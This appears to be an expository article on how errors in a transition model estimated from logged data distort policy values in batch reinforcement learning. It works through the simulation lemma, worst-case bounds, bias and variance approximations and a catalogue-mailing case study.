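# Why policy values estimated from logged data can mislead: model-estimation error in batch reinforcement learning

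## What does it mean to value a policy from logged data?

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well a decision rule would perform from records of decisions that a different rule made. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose a sequence of actions when each action changes the situation in which the next is chosen. A hospital might want to know how well a new dosing rule would work before any patient receives it. A mail-order firm might want to know how much a new mailing rule would earn before it prints the catalogues. Both have years of records, and testing a bad rule live could harm patients or lose money. Reinforcement learning from a fixed set of records is called batch, or offline, reinforcement learning.

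One way to value the new rule is to estimate from the records how the environment responds to each action, then compute what the rule would earn if the environment responded exactly that way. Even if the computation is exact, the estimated environment has errors because it is based on finitely many observations, and those errors carry over into the computed value.

### States, actions and value

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and an average reward r(s, a) for taking that action in that state. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing each action in each state. The target policy is the one being valued, and the behaviour policy is the one that produced the logged data.

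Rewards arrive over many steps, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the later ones count. At γ = 0.9, a dollar ten steps away counts as 35 cents. The value of a policy from state s is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns from there:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s ]

Nobody has to add up the infinite sum. The stream of rewards from s consists of one reward now and then the stream from whatever state comes next, discounted once because it starts a step later. That observation is the Bellman equation:

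V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

There is one such equation for each state, and all of them are linear in the unknown values. Averaging over the policy's own action probabilities turns the transition probabilities into a square matrix P, with one row per state, and the rewards into a vector r. The equations then read V = r + γPV, and their solution is

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists, for a reason that Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, give in a few lines. Each entry of Px is a weighted average of the entries of x, so multiplying a vector by γP always shrinks its largest entry, and no vector except zero can equal γP times itself. The inverse also has a concrete meaning. It equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, so its entry for states s and s′ is the expected number of visits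 to s′ after a start in s, with later visits discounted.

### From a log to an estimated model

All of this takes P and r as given, as the classical theory does. In the offline setting they have to come from the log: a fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states. When states and actions are few, counting is enough. Write N(s, a) for the number of times action a appears in state s, and N(s, a, s′) for the number of those occasions on which s′ came next. Then

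P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

and r̂(s, a) is the average of the rewards logged after taking a in s. Together these form the estimated model. A pair with N(s, a) = 0 has no estimate at all, and Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, simply assume that the log contains every pair at least once. Counting also becomes hopeless when there are very many states. In high-dimensional problems, as *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) points out, modelling the transitions can be harder than estimating the value function directly.

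Putting the estimates into the Bellman equation in place of the true quantities gives the model-based estimate:

V̂ = (I − γP̂)⁻¹ r̂

It is also called the plug-in estimate, a name that Pananjady and Wainwright (2019) trace to this substitution in *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning*. The lecture notes *Certainty Equivalence* use that term for the underlying two-step method of estimating the model statistically and then planning with the estimated model.

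It may seem odd that records made under one policy can value another. The reason is that P̂(s′ | s, a) describes what followed an action on the occasions when someone took it. How often the behaviour policy took the action affects how precise the estimate is, but the quantity under estimation stays the same. The target policy enters only afterwards, when its probabilities π(a | s) combine the rows. A plain average of the returns in the log, by contrast, estimates the value of the behaviour policy. (Importance weighting, which needs no model, corrects such an average by reweighting the logged outcomes.)

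### A two-state example

Suppose a catalogue firm sorts its customers into active and lapsed, and at each mailing date either mails a customer or skips them. Its log has forty records, with rewards in dollars after subtracting the cost of mailing.

| State | Action | N(s, a) | Next state active | Next state lapsed | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Mail | 10 | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| Active | Skip | 10 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
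| Lapsed | Mail | 10 | 3 | 7 | −7 |
| Lapsed | Skip | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The target policy is to mail everyone, always, so only the two "mail" rows matter. From the active state the estimated chance of staying active is 0.8, and the average reward is 4.80. From the lapsed state the estimated chance of returning is 0.3, and the average reward is −0.70. With γ = 0.9 the Bellman equations are

V̂(active) = 4.80 + 0.9 [ 0.8 V̂(active) + 0.2 V̂(lapsed) ]

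V̂(lapsed) = −0.70 + 0.9 [ 0.3 V̂(active) + 0.7 V̂(lapsed) ]

Collecting terms gives 0.28 V̂(active) − 0.18 V̂(lapsed) = 4.80 and −0.27 V̂(active) + 0.37 V̂(lapsed) = −0.70. The solution is V̂(active) = 30 and V̂(lapsed) = 20.

The same log can be used to value a rule that mails only active customers. The row for skipping lapsed customers then replaces the row for mailing them, and the values are about 24.65 and 11.68. So under the estimated model, mailing lapsed customers is better even though each such mailing loses 70 cents on average, because some of these customers come back. The method is attractive because it accounts for consequences several steps away, for policies that the firm may never have run.

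### The estimate, the true value and a single return

The $30 is an estimate, which is easy to confuse with the policy's true expected value or with the return the firm sees from one customer.

Suppose that the true probability of bringing back a lapsed customer by mail is 0.2, and that everything else in the two "mail" rows is correct. Ten mailings would then produce exactly three returns about one time in five, so a log like this one would not be unusual. Solving the equations with 0.2 in place of 0.3 gives true values of about $26.48 for an active customer and $14.52 for a lapsed one, so the estimate of $30 for an active customer is about $3.52 too high. A single customer's total can't show whether the estimate is right, because totals vary widely even if every visit to a state pays exactly its average reward. An active customer who never lapsed would bring in $48, and one who lapsed at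 once and never came back would cost the firm $1.50.

A point estimate is a single number with no statement of its uncertainty. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, argue that point estimates are not enough when the stakes are high, because a policy can look superior through statistical noise alone. They aim to estimate the whole distribution of the error V̂ − V, the difference between the policy's estimated and true values.

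### Two kinds of variance, and the experiments that reveal them

The example has two separate sources of chance. In *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) called them internal and parametric variance and associated each with an experiment.

Internal variance is the variance in discounted return that remains even when the model is known perfectly. Runs that start in the same state and follow the same policy can still have different returns because transitions and rewards are random. In the two-state example, if the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3 were exactly right and each visit yielded its average reward, the return from an active customer would have a standard deviation of about $8.60 around its mean of $30.

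Parametric variance is the variance of V̂ across repeated logs, when a new model is estimated from each log and solved. V̂ varies because each log contains a different finite sample. With ten records for each pair, a first-order calculation puts the standard deviation of V̂(active) at roughly $8.80, counting only errors in the transition probabilities. Mannor and colleagues measured this variation on an artificial ten-state process whose true value was 1.78. They drew 200 samples from each state, estimated the value, and repeated the procedure a thousand times. The estimates scattered around 1.78 widely enough for the researchers to call the deviation significant.

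The two standard deviations in the example happen to be close because of the sample size, but they shrink in different ways. If the firm mails a million active customers who behave independently, the standard deviation of their average return is $8.60 divided by a thousand, or less than a cent, so internal variance nearly disappears. The model's error stays the same, because the firm applies the same mistaken figure to every customer. If it budgeted $30 per customer when the true figure was $26.48, it would almost certainly fall about $3.5 million short. Only more logged data can reduce parametric variance.

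The firm behind the research sold women's clothing by catalogue and had the purchase histories of about 1.72 million customers. Mannor and colleagues sorted these customers into 64 states by how recently and how often they had bought and how much they had spent. In the 2004 analysis, they divided the database into segments, estimated the value of the firm's existing policy from each, and measured how much the estimates varied. The standard deviation was 6.4 per cent of the value with 0.66 million transactions per segment, and still 2.9 per cent with 16.26 million. It therefore fell to just under half, whereas under the usual square-root rule that much extra data would have reduced it to about a fifth. The 2.9 per cent figure is rough, however, because the database yields only about ten segments of the larger size.

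Most analysts have a single log and cannot repeat the second experiment. Mannor and colleagues derived formulas that approximate the bias and variance from the counts in that log. Wang and colleagues instead use the estimated model to generate artificial runs and study how estimates vary across them. More recent work often uses the term epistemic uncertainty for uncertainty that comes from not knowing the model, and usually treats it in Bayesian terms, where the data stay fixed and the unknown model varies. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) has a toy case in which two unknown quantities can each take two values. This gives four possible models, and the variance of interest is how much the value varies across them.

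### Where the question came from

Matthew Sobel published an expression for internal variance in discounted problems in 1982, long before there was a literature on parametric variance. Operations researchers, who applied Markov decision processes to inventories, transport and power systems, mostly assumed that an accurate model was available. They expected the parameters to be estimated by ordinary statistical methods and gave little attention to how finite data affected the resulting values. Work on learning while acting was an exception, but according to Mannor and colleagues, it addressed whether methods converge in the long run and did not provide standard errors or confidence intervals. Economists who fitted dynamic models to the behaviour of firms and workers also computed values from point estimates, and had examined the effect of parameter error only by simulation.

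In 2004, Shie Mannor, Duncan Simester, Peng Sun and John Tsitsiklis wrote that the bias and variance of these estimates had received surprisingly little attention. In their longer 2007 paper, they said their study was, to their knowledge, the first of parametric bias and variance in Markov decision processes.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Parametric variance is the error that remains when the model has the right form but its parameters are uncertain. More data reduces this error. The method also relies on three assumptions about the model's form, and if any of them is false, more data of the same kind will not correct the resulting error.

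The state has to be Markov, meaning that once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. A catalogue customer who buys gifts every December and one who has just moved into the area may have the same recency, frequency and spending, yet respond differently to the next mailing. Mannor and colleagues warned that their findings depend on the Markov assumption, and in their 2007 experiments they made sure it held by sampling individual transitions instead of whole customer histories. Those experiments are therefore good evidence about sampling error, but provide little evidence about whether three measures are enough to describe a customer. A common remedy, described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to include the last few observations in the state, although this still misses longer-range dependence. Adding to the state also requires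 more data, because one more measure with four levels would turn the 64 states into 256 and leave each with a quarter as many records on average.

The environment must also stay the same. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) defines the process with stationary transition probabilities and reward distributions, meaning that they do not change over time. The catalogue firm's mailing records ran from 1996 through 2002. If buying habits shifted during those years, the counts mix older and newer behaviour, and the estimated model describes an average that matches no actual point in the records and may not resemble conditions when the firm uses the policy.

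Finally, the log has to record everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose staff preferred to send catalogues to people who had telephoned to ask about a coat, but nobody logged the calls. Mailed customers would then buy more than skipped ones, partly because they already meant to buy, and r̂ would include the whole difference as an effect of the catalogue. This problem is called unobserved confounding. Wang and colleagues cite recent work on confidence intervals designed for it, but the plain count-based estimate does not correct for it. Collecting more records in the same way would make that estimate more precise without removing the bias.

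## How does a small error in the model become a large error in value?

Suppose that all three assumptions hold, so that sampling error is the only source of error in the estimated model. In the catalogue example, estimating one probability as 0.3 instead of the true 0.2 overstated an active customer's value by $3.52. An exact formula gives that figure and shows why an error of the same size elsewhere in the model, or under another discount factor, could have changed the value far more or not at all.

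### The simulation identity

The true values and the estimated values each satisfy a Bellman equation:

V = r + γPV

V̂ = r̂ + γP̂V̂

Subtracting the second from the first gives

V − V̂ = r − r̂ + γPV − γP̂V̂

The last two terms are awkward, because both the matrix and the vector change between them. Adding and subtracting γPV̂ separates the two changes:

V − V̂ = r − r̂ + γP(V − V̂) + γ(P − P̂)V̂

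The unknown V − V̂ now stands on both sides. Moving γP(V − V̂) to the left and multiplying through by the inverse of I − γP gives the simulation identity:

V − V̂ = (I − γP)⁻¹ [ r − r̂ + γ(P − P̂)V̂ ]

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) proves the result by the same subtraction. The proof involves no approximation, so the result holds for large errors as well as small ones.

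Each entry in the bracket is the one-step prediction error for one state, which is the error in the reward plus the error in the expected value of the next state. The inverse gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state, as before. So the identity multiplies each state's one-step error by that number and adds up the results.

For the catalogue firm, the estimated rewards and the "active" row were right, so the bracket is zero for active customers. For lapsed customers, the estimated model shifts 0.1 of probability from a next state worth $20 to one worth $30. That overstates the next value by $1.00, or 90 cents after discounting. Under the true probabilities, a customer who starts active makes 3.91 discounted visits to the lapsed state, so the model overstates that customer's value by 3.91 times 90 cents, or $3.52.

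A model error has no effect on the estimated value if either factor is zero. Both sets of transition probabilities sum to one, so only differences in value between next states matter. If active and lapsed customers had the same value, the wrong probability would have caused no error in the estimate. Errors in the two "skip" rows also have no effect, because the number of visits to those rows is zero.

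Ariq and Ahmad also write the identity in terms of occupancy, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state and action. The error in value is then the average one-step error, weighted by the target policy's occupancy and multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). In the example, a customer who starts active is lapsed for 39 per cent of discounted time, and 1/(1 − γ) is 10.

The identity can also be written with the visits from the estimated model and the values from the true one, as Jamieson does in a University of Washington lecture on statistical reinforcement learning. The $3.52 is then 3.27 visits at just under $1.08 each. Each version contains something the analyst doesn't know, either the true transitions or the true values, so neither can be used to correct the estimate.

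### The worst case

A bound follows from the identity if one lets every part of it be as bad as possible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Let ε be the largest total absolute error in any row of the transition matrix, meaning the sum of |P − P̂| over all next states. Half of ε is probability that the estimated model puts in the wrong place, and the other half is the same probability missing from the right place. The worst one-step mistake therefore moves ε/2 of probability between a state worth nothing and a state worth 1/(1 − γ). The policy makes 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits in all, so if the rewards are correct

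|V − V̂| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

When γ = 0.99, a model error of ε = 0.01, which few analysts would worry about, can shift the estimated value by about half its range. Values run from 0 to 100. At each step, the model can misplace 0.005 of probability across a value gap of 100, producing an error of 0.5, or 0.495 after discounting. Over 100 discounted visits, these errors can add up to 49.5.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because a transition error recurs at every step and each time affects the value of all the remaining steps. A reward error also recurs, but each occurrence changes only that step's reward. If every reward were off by 0.01, the value would be off by at most 1 point out of 100, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly treats reward error as the milder problem. For a task that lasts H steps with no discounting, the corresponding bound is εH(H −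 1)/4, which also grows with the square of the horizon, so discounting isn't the cause of the squared term.

The original simulation lemma comes from Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They were studying how often an exploring agent must try each action in a state before its model of that state is accurate enough. Their lemma guarantees that every policy's value is within a chosen tolerance of the truth, provided that the error in every reward and transition probability is at most of the order of (tolerance / NTG)², where N is the number of states, T the horizon and G the largest return possible in T steps. The horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) times a logarithm. For γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1 and a tolerance of one point, the horizon is about 460 steps. The number of trials they needed grew with the fourth power of NTG, which is polynomial, as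 they set out to show, but too large to be practical.

Later work restated the condition in terms of the total error in each row, which leads to the 49.5. That figure is still too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh 0.005 of probability at every step, without end. After 200 steps the misplaced probability would add up to more than there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and estimated distributions over states still overlap. At least 99.5 per cent of the overlap survives each step, so it shrinks towards zero and can never become negative. With correct rewards their bound is

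|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

For ε = 0.01 the two bounds compare as follows.

| γ | Largest possible value | Classical bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

At γ = 0.999, the classical bound is five times the largest possible error. The newer bound is 833, which is below the maximum of 1,000 but still large. Nobody can improve on it without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give a case that attains it. In their case, the true process always stays in a state with reward 1, while the estimated model has a 0.005 chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with reward 0. At γ = 0.99, the true value in this example is 100 and the estimate is 66.9.

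### Why typical errors are much smaller

The value error comes close to the bound only if the model's error is at its maximum in every state the policy visits and always shifts probability in the same direction between the best and worst possible futures. Sampling error rarely follows this pattern. The errors in different rows come from different records, so some raise the value and others lower it, and they partly cancel when the inverse adds them up. The states that can follow a given action also often have similar values, so errors in their probabilities have less effect on the estimate.

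*Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dong and Lam, 2019) derives a formula for the large-sample variance of the estimated value. For each state-action pair, the formula adds the variance of the reward to a term for the variance of the next state's value, then divides the sum by how often the pair appears in the log. The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ carries these contributions through to the variance of the estimated value. Errors in a pair's estimated transition probabilities add little if the likely next states all have about the same value.

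How much difference this makes depends on the process. Pananjady and Wainwright analyze one with three states and known rewards. The classical argument gives an error proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², and a later worst-case argument gives 1/(1 − γ)^(3/2). Their own analysis uses the variances of the particular process and gives 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the two older results are too large by factors of 100 and 10. Since error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, an analyst who used them to choose a sample size would collect 10,000 or 100 times as much data as necessary.

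Real data show a similar gap. In their 2007 paper, Mannor and colleagues varied the discount factor in the catalogue problem, using subsamples of about 1.6 million observations each. The standard deviation of the estimate was 3.6 per cent of the value at γ = 0.5, 3.3 per cent at 0.98 and 5.3 per cent at 0.996. Over that range, the classical bound grows about 250-fold as a share of the largest possible value. This difference may be partly because noise in the rewards dominated at short horizons, and its share of the value need not grow with the horizon. Still, the rise at 0.996 fits the researchers' warning that a small error in P̂ can become a large one in V̂ when γ is close to one.

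### The survival chain

A process with a single unknown number shows the mechanism without any matrices. A subscriber pays one dollar a month and renews each month with probability p. When the subscriber leaves, the payments stop for good. The Bellman equation is V = 1 + γpV, so

V = 1 / (1 − γp)

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the true p is 0.9. The subscriber is then worth $9.17. An estimate of 0.95 for p gives $16.81, and an estimate of 0.85 gives $6.31. Errors of this size are common in a short log, because with 36 recorded renewal decisions the standard deviation of p̂ is 0.05.

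The two errors in p̂ are equally large, but the first overstates the value by $7.63 and the second understates it by only $2.87. In the simulation identity, both cases have the same 9.17 true discounted payments and the same 0.05 error in probability, but they differ in V̂, the value the model assigns to a renewal. When p̂ is too high, V̂ is too high as well, so the error in probability is multiplied by an inflated value. When p̂ is too low, the error is multiplied by a smaller value and has less effect. As a result, even errors in p̂ that are symmetric around the truth make the estimated value too high on average.

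The error in value also depends on how long the process lasts. If the true p is 0.99, the subscriber is worth $50.25, but an estimate of 0.995 gives $66.89. This error in p̂ is a tenth of the earlier one, but it overstates the value by more than twice as many dollars.

The worst-case bounds look very loose here. Mistaking 0.9 for 0.95 gives a total row error of 0.1. For that row error, the classical bound on the value error is 495 and Lobel and Parr's is 83.2, but the actual error is 7.63. Both bounds allow for a process that runs as long as the discount factor permits, around 100 steps, whereas this one usually ends after about ten. An analyst who knows that customers leave, patients are discharged or machines wear out has reason to expect a smaller error than they would from γ alone.

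### Accurate predictions, inaccurate values

The usual way to check a model is to test how well it predicts the next state on records not used to fit it. This check can reveal little. In the survival chain, a model that always predicts the more likely outcome will predict renewal and be right 90 per cent of the time, whether p̂ is 0.85, 0.9 or 0.95. Log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, is more sensitive. It rises from 0.325 at the true p to 0.346 at 0.95, an increase of only 6 per cent, although the estimated value is then 83 per cent too high.

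A one-step score averages over the states and actions in the log, but the error in value depends on the states and actions that the target policy would visit. The score also penalises a wrong probability regardless of how much the possible next states differ in value, and it can't show whether many small errors shift the value estimate in the same direction. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma that replaces the worst row error with the average error on the log, which an analyst can at least estimate. This version adds a term for how far the target policy departs from the behaviour policy.

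When the state is continuous, like the position of a robot arm, each prediction the model makes becomes the input to its next one, so errors can compound. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a short proof of an upper bound on the resulting error. If each step adds an error of at most e, and the learned model multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, then the error after K steps is at most e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹). With e = 0.01 and K = 50, this bound is about 0.1 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1, and 11.6 for L = 1.1.

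Experiments also show that the growth of prediction errors depends mostly on the system itself. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks on a simulated system whose stability they could adjust. When the system was clearly stable, the prediction error soon levelled off. As it approached instability, accuracy deteriorated quickly, and once it was unstable, the errors grew too fast to plot. Prediction errors therefore multiply with every step in unstable systems, not in all systems as is often claimed. An analyst can't tell from a one-step score which kind of system produced the log.

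Other evidence comes from planning, where a controller uses the model to choose its actions. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues started with a model that let a controller balance a simulated pole with a reward of 176. They then searched for small changes to the model's last layer that would lower the reward without worsening its predictions. The reward fell to 98, while the predictive score improved slightly. Because the search was deliberate, this result proves that such models exist but provides little evidence of how often ordinary training produces them. They also trained 1,000 models of the pole task and found no clear relation between predictive score and reward on data covering the whole range of states. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023)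 surveys the research on this problem.

A recent reproduction study, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026), supports the same conclusion with weaker evidence. It compared three versions of a model that plans a route between two rooms. Their one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. Over short distances, the more accurate versions reached more goals. Over long distances, the least accurate version did best by a wide margin, and the other two finished farther from the goal than random actions did. The study used one simple task and a single training run per version, so its result can serve as a counterexample but doesn't establish a general rule.

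Planning results mix the model's errors with the planner's exploitation of them. A cleaner test holds the policy fixed and compares its success inside the model with its success outside. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports such a test for eight robot policies, each run from the same 300 starting positions in a standard simulator and in learned video models. Success rates in the simulator ranged from 29 to 85 per cent. One video model's estimates differed from these rates by 8.3 percentage points on average, and a better model's by 2.8. The weaker model's estimates for the three best policies were too low by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. Because the shortfall was largest for the best policies, it also distorted comparisons between policies. One plausible reason for this pattern is that a model's mistakes can spoil a run that would have succeeded but do little harm to one that would have failed anyway.

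Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, recommend judging a model for this use on long simulated runs instead of single steps. They compared video models over 40 seconds of simulated robot work and found that several began plausibly but later got the camera's viewpoint wrong or confused one object with another. Another remedy is to change which errors the training penalizes most. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that, since Lobel and Parr's result rules out a better general bound, any improvement has to come from the way the model is fitted. In the pole-balancing study, giving more weight to training examples near an expert's path improved control when data were scarce. This required knowing a near-optimal path in advance, and an analyst with only a log seldom knows one.

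## For a policy fixed in advance, is the estimate biased or only noisy?

The estimate is both biased and noisy, but in a log of reasonable size the noise is usually much larger than the bias. In the survival chain, for example, errors in p̂ that were symmetric around the true p made the estimated value too high on average. In 2007, Mannor and colleagues derived formulas for the size of both effects in any finite process, provided the analyst chose the policy before looking at the log. Choosing the policy from the same log adds another, often larger, bias.

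### Where the bias comes from

The estimated transition probabilities and rewards are both unbiased. Over repeated logs with N(s, a) records of action a in state s, the expected number that lead to s′ is N(s, a)P(s′ | s, a), so the expected value of P̂ is P. Likewise, the expected value of the average logged reward is r.

Suppose the analyst knew P exactly and had to estimate only the rewards. The estimated value would then be a sum of the estimated rewards, each weighted by the expected number of visits to its state, and these weights would be fixed. Overestimating a reward by ten cents would raise the sum as much as underestimating it by ten cents would lower it, so the errors would average out over repeated logs, adding noise to the estimate but no bias.

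Errors in P̂ behave differently because P̂ is inside the inverse, which equals I + γP̂ + γ²P̂² + … The term γP̂ is right on average. The term with P̂² generally isn't, because a process that returns to a state uses the same estimated row twice, so the error in that row is multiplied by itself. In the survival chain, the estimated chance of two renewals in succession is p̂², and the average of p̂² is p² plus the variance of p̂. With p = 0.9 and 50 recorded renewal decisions, that average is 0.8118 instead of 0.81. The excess is tiny, but later terms contain similar ones, and they add up in the estimated value.

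This bias doesn't arise when a process never returns to a state. Wang and colleagues study tasks of a fixed length and estimate the transitions at each step separately, so every path multiplies estimates from different rows, whose errors are independent. If the number of records for each row is fixed, the estimated value is right on average. But catalogue customers can lapse and become active again, so the firm's estimates are biased.

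### The second-order expansion

Write Δ for the error P̂ − P and ρ for the error r̂ − r, and let X stand for (I − γP)⁻¹, the matrix of expected discounted visits. Multiplying out the series gives

V̂ = V + γXΔV + Xρ + γ²XΔXΔV + γXΔXρ + …

The terms γXΔV and Xρ each contain a single error. They average to zero and supply most of the noise. The next two terms contain products of two errors, which need not average to zero, and these supply the bias. Mannor and colleagues drop everything beyond second order and obtain

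bias of V̂ ≈ γ²XQV + γXB

covariance of V̂ ≈ XWX′

where X′ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. The square root of a diagonal entry of XWX′ is the standard deviation of one state's estimated value.

The matrices Q and B both involve the returns to a state s, meaning the expected discounted number of visits to s, counted from the next state onwards. The estimated returns use P̂ for the step out of s and the true probabilities after that.

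| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q | A matrix whose entry for s and s′ is the covariance, over repeated logs, between the estimated probability of moving from s to s′ and the estimated returns to s |
| B | A vector whose entry for s is the covariance between the estimated reward in s and the estimated returns to s |
| W | A diagonal matrix whose entry for s is the variance of the one-step estimate made in s |

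In full, the entry of W for state s is

W(s) = Σₐ π(a | s)² Var[ reward + γV(s′) | s, a ] / N(s, a)

The entry of QV for state s is the covariance between the estimated value of the next state and the estimate of how often the process returns to s. If the next states that lead back to s are also the valuable ones, a log that happens to contain too many transitions to them overstates both quantities, and s contributes an upward bias. If the process returns to s mainly through low-value states, s contributes a downward bias. The two-state catalogue example has one state of each kind. If its estimated probabilities were the true ones, ten records per pair would make the estimated value of an active customer about 57 cents too high on average and that of a lapsed customer about 42 cents too low. Both estimates have a standard deviation of nearly $9, so neither bias would be noticeable in practice.

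The vector B matters only when the reward depends on where the process goes next. For example, a customer who places an order pays the firm and also becomes a recent buyer. A log that happens to contain unusually many orders therefore overstates both the reward and the chance of reaching a good state. Reward errors are then correlated with errors in P̂, so they can contribute to the bias.

Every entry of Q, B and W has a count in its denominator. N is the smallest count among the state-action pairs the policy uses. If the other counts grow in proportion to N, the bias and the variance therefore both shrink like 1/N, and the standard deviation shrinks like 1/√N. Four times as much data then cuts the bias to a quarter and the standard deviation to a half.

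### How good the approximation is

The survival chain has only one uncertain row, and its payment of one dollar doesn't depend on whether the subscriber renews, so B is zero. The formulas reduce to

bias ≈ γ²V³ p(1 − p) / N

standard deviation ≈ γV² √( p(1 − p) / N )

where N is the number of recorded renewal decisions. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.9, the true value is $9.17. The exact figures below come from averaging over every possible log of each size.

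| N | Approximate bias | Exact bias | Approximate standard deviation | Exact standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.36 | $2.19 | $3.5 | $8.4 |
| 500 | $0.14 | $0.14 | $1.1 | $1.2 |
| 5,000 | $0.014 | $0.014 | $0.35 | $0.35 |

With 5,000 decisions the approximation is excellent. With 50 it is far too optimistic, mostly because of a few extreme logs. About one log in 194 contains fifty renewals and no departures. The estimate of p is then 1, so the subscriber in the model never leaves and the estimated value is $100. Fifty decisions are too few because they include only five departures on average, and the value depends heavily on how often subscribers depart.

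Dividing the two formulas gives a bias of about γV√(p(1 − p)/N) standard deviations. This ratio grows with V, so bias matters more in longer processes.

### The mail-order experiment

Mannor and colleagues tested their formulas on the catalogue firm's records, which cover 133 mailing dates and 164 million observations. Each observation is one customer at one mailing date, even if the firm sent no catalogue or the customer bought nothing. The reward is revenue minus the cost of the goods and a mailing cost of about 65 cents per catalogue.

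The researchers treated the model estimated from all 1.72 million customers as the truth and measured how much estimates from smaller logs differed from it. They divided the data at random into 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations, estimated a model from each, and used each model to value the firm's own mailing policy at γ = 0.98, weighting the 64 states equally. This is a favourable test because the policy being evaluated also produced the log.

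The full data gave a value of $28.54. The 250 subsample estimates averaged $28.65, and the 11-cent difference was not statistically significant. Their standard deviation was $0.97, so an analyst with only one subsample could easily have been off by a dollar. Of the 250 estimates, 95 per cent lay between $26.59 and $30.49, a range equal to almost 14 per cent of the full-data value. The estimates varied this much even though a typical subsample had about 10,000 observations per state and about 1,400 for each transition that customers can make.

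Mannor and colleagues also varied the discount factor. They measured the bias on subsamples of about 1.6 million observations and checked their formula for the standard deviation on the smaller subsamples. If estimates are unbiased and normally distributed, 68 per cent should fall within one standard deviation of the true value and 95 per cent within two.

| γ | Bias, as % of value | Within one standard deviation | Within two |
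|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 67.7% | 95.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 69.1% | 94.8% |
| 0.98 | 0.42 | 68.8% | 95.5% |
| 0.991 | 0.99 | 66.6% | 94.9% |
| 0.996 | 2.38 | 63.0% | 92.2% |

The bias figures are averages of absolute values, so chance differences add to them and the smallest may be overstated. Bias still clearly grows as γ approaches 1. Between γ = 0.98 and γ = 0.996 it rose almost sixfold, while the standard deviation rose by a factor of only 1.6. In the survival chain, bias also grows faster than noise as the horizon lengthens.

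The researchers attribute the poorer coverage at a discount factor of 0.996 to the terms that their approximation drops. This is plausible, because their 2004 paper justifies dropping those terms when the error in P̂ is smaller than (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.004 here, whereas the largest error in a single transition probability averaged 0.011. But the bias may explain most of the shortfall. It was about 0.45 of a standard deviation, and the comparison seems to have used uncorrected estimates. A normal estimate with that much bias falls within one standard deviation of the truth 63.5 per cent of the time and within two 93.2 per cent of the time, close to the figures in the table.

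### Why did the noise fall so slowly?

In the 2004 catalogue analysis by Mannor and colleagues, the standard deviation fell much more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. Scaling up from the smallest segments, the rule predicts 2.1 per cent for segments of 5.91 million transactions, but the measured figure was 3.8 per cent. The database yields about 28 segments of that size, too many for chance to explain the gap. In the 2007 results, the standard deviation also barely fell, from 3.4 per cent at 657,000 observations to 3.3 per cent at 1.6 million.

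Neither paper explains the slow decline. The 2004 paper reports that its variance estimates fitted the catalogue data less tightly than simulated data, and suggests that the customers did not follow a real Markov process. That could make the predicted spread wrong at every sample size, but it probably would not slow the decline. An estimate built from independently sampled customers eventually tightens at the square-root rate whether or not each customer's behaviour is Markov.

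Any other explanation is conjecture. The 2004 segments may have differed systematically, for instance if customers whom the firm recruited at the same time ended up in the same segment, and such differences would not average out as the segments grew. In 2007, however, the researchers assigned the data at random, so the more likely cause there is the rarest states. Equal weighting gives a state with few customers as much influence as one with many, and a small subsample may contain none of that state's unusual transitions or very large orders. A larger subsample would include some of them, and the noise they add would offset part of the gain from more data.

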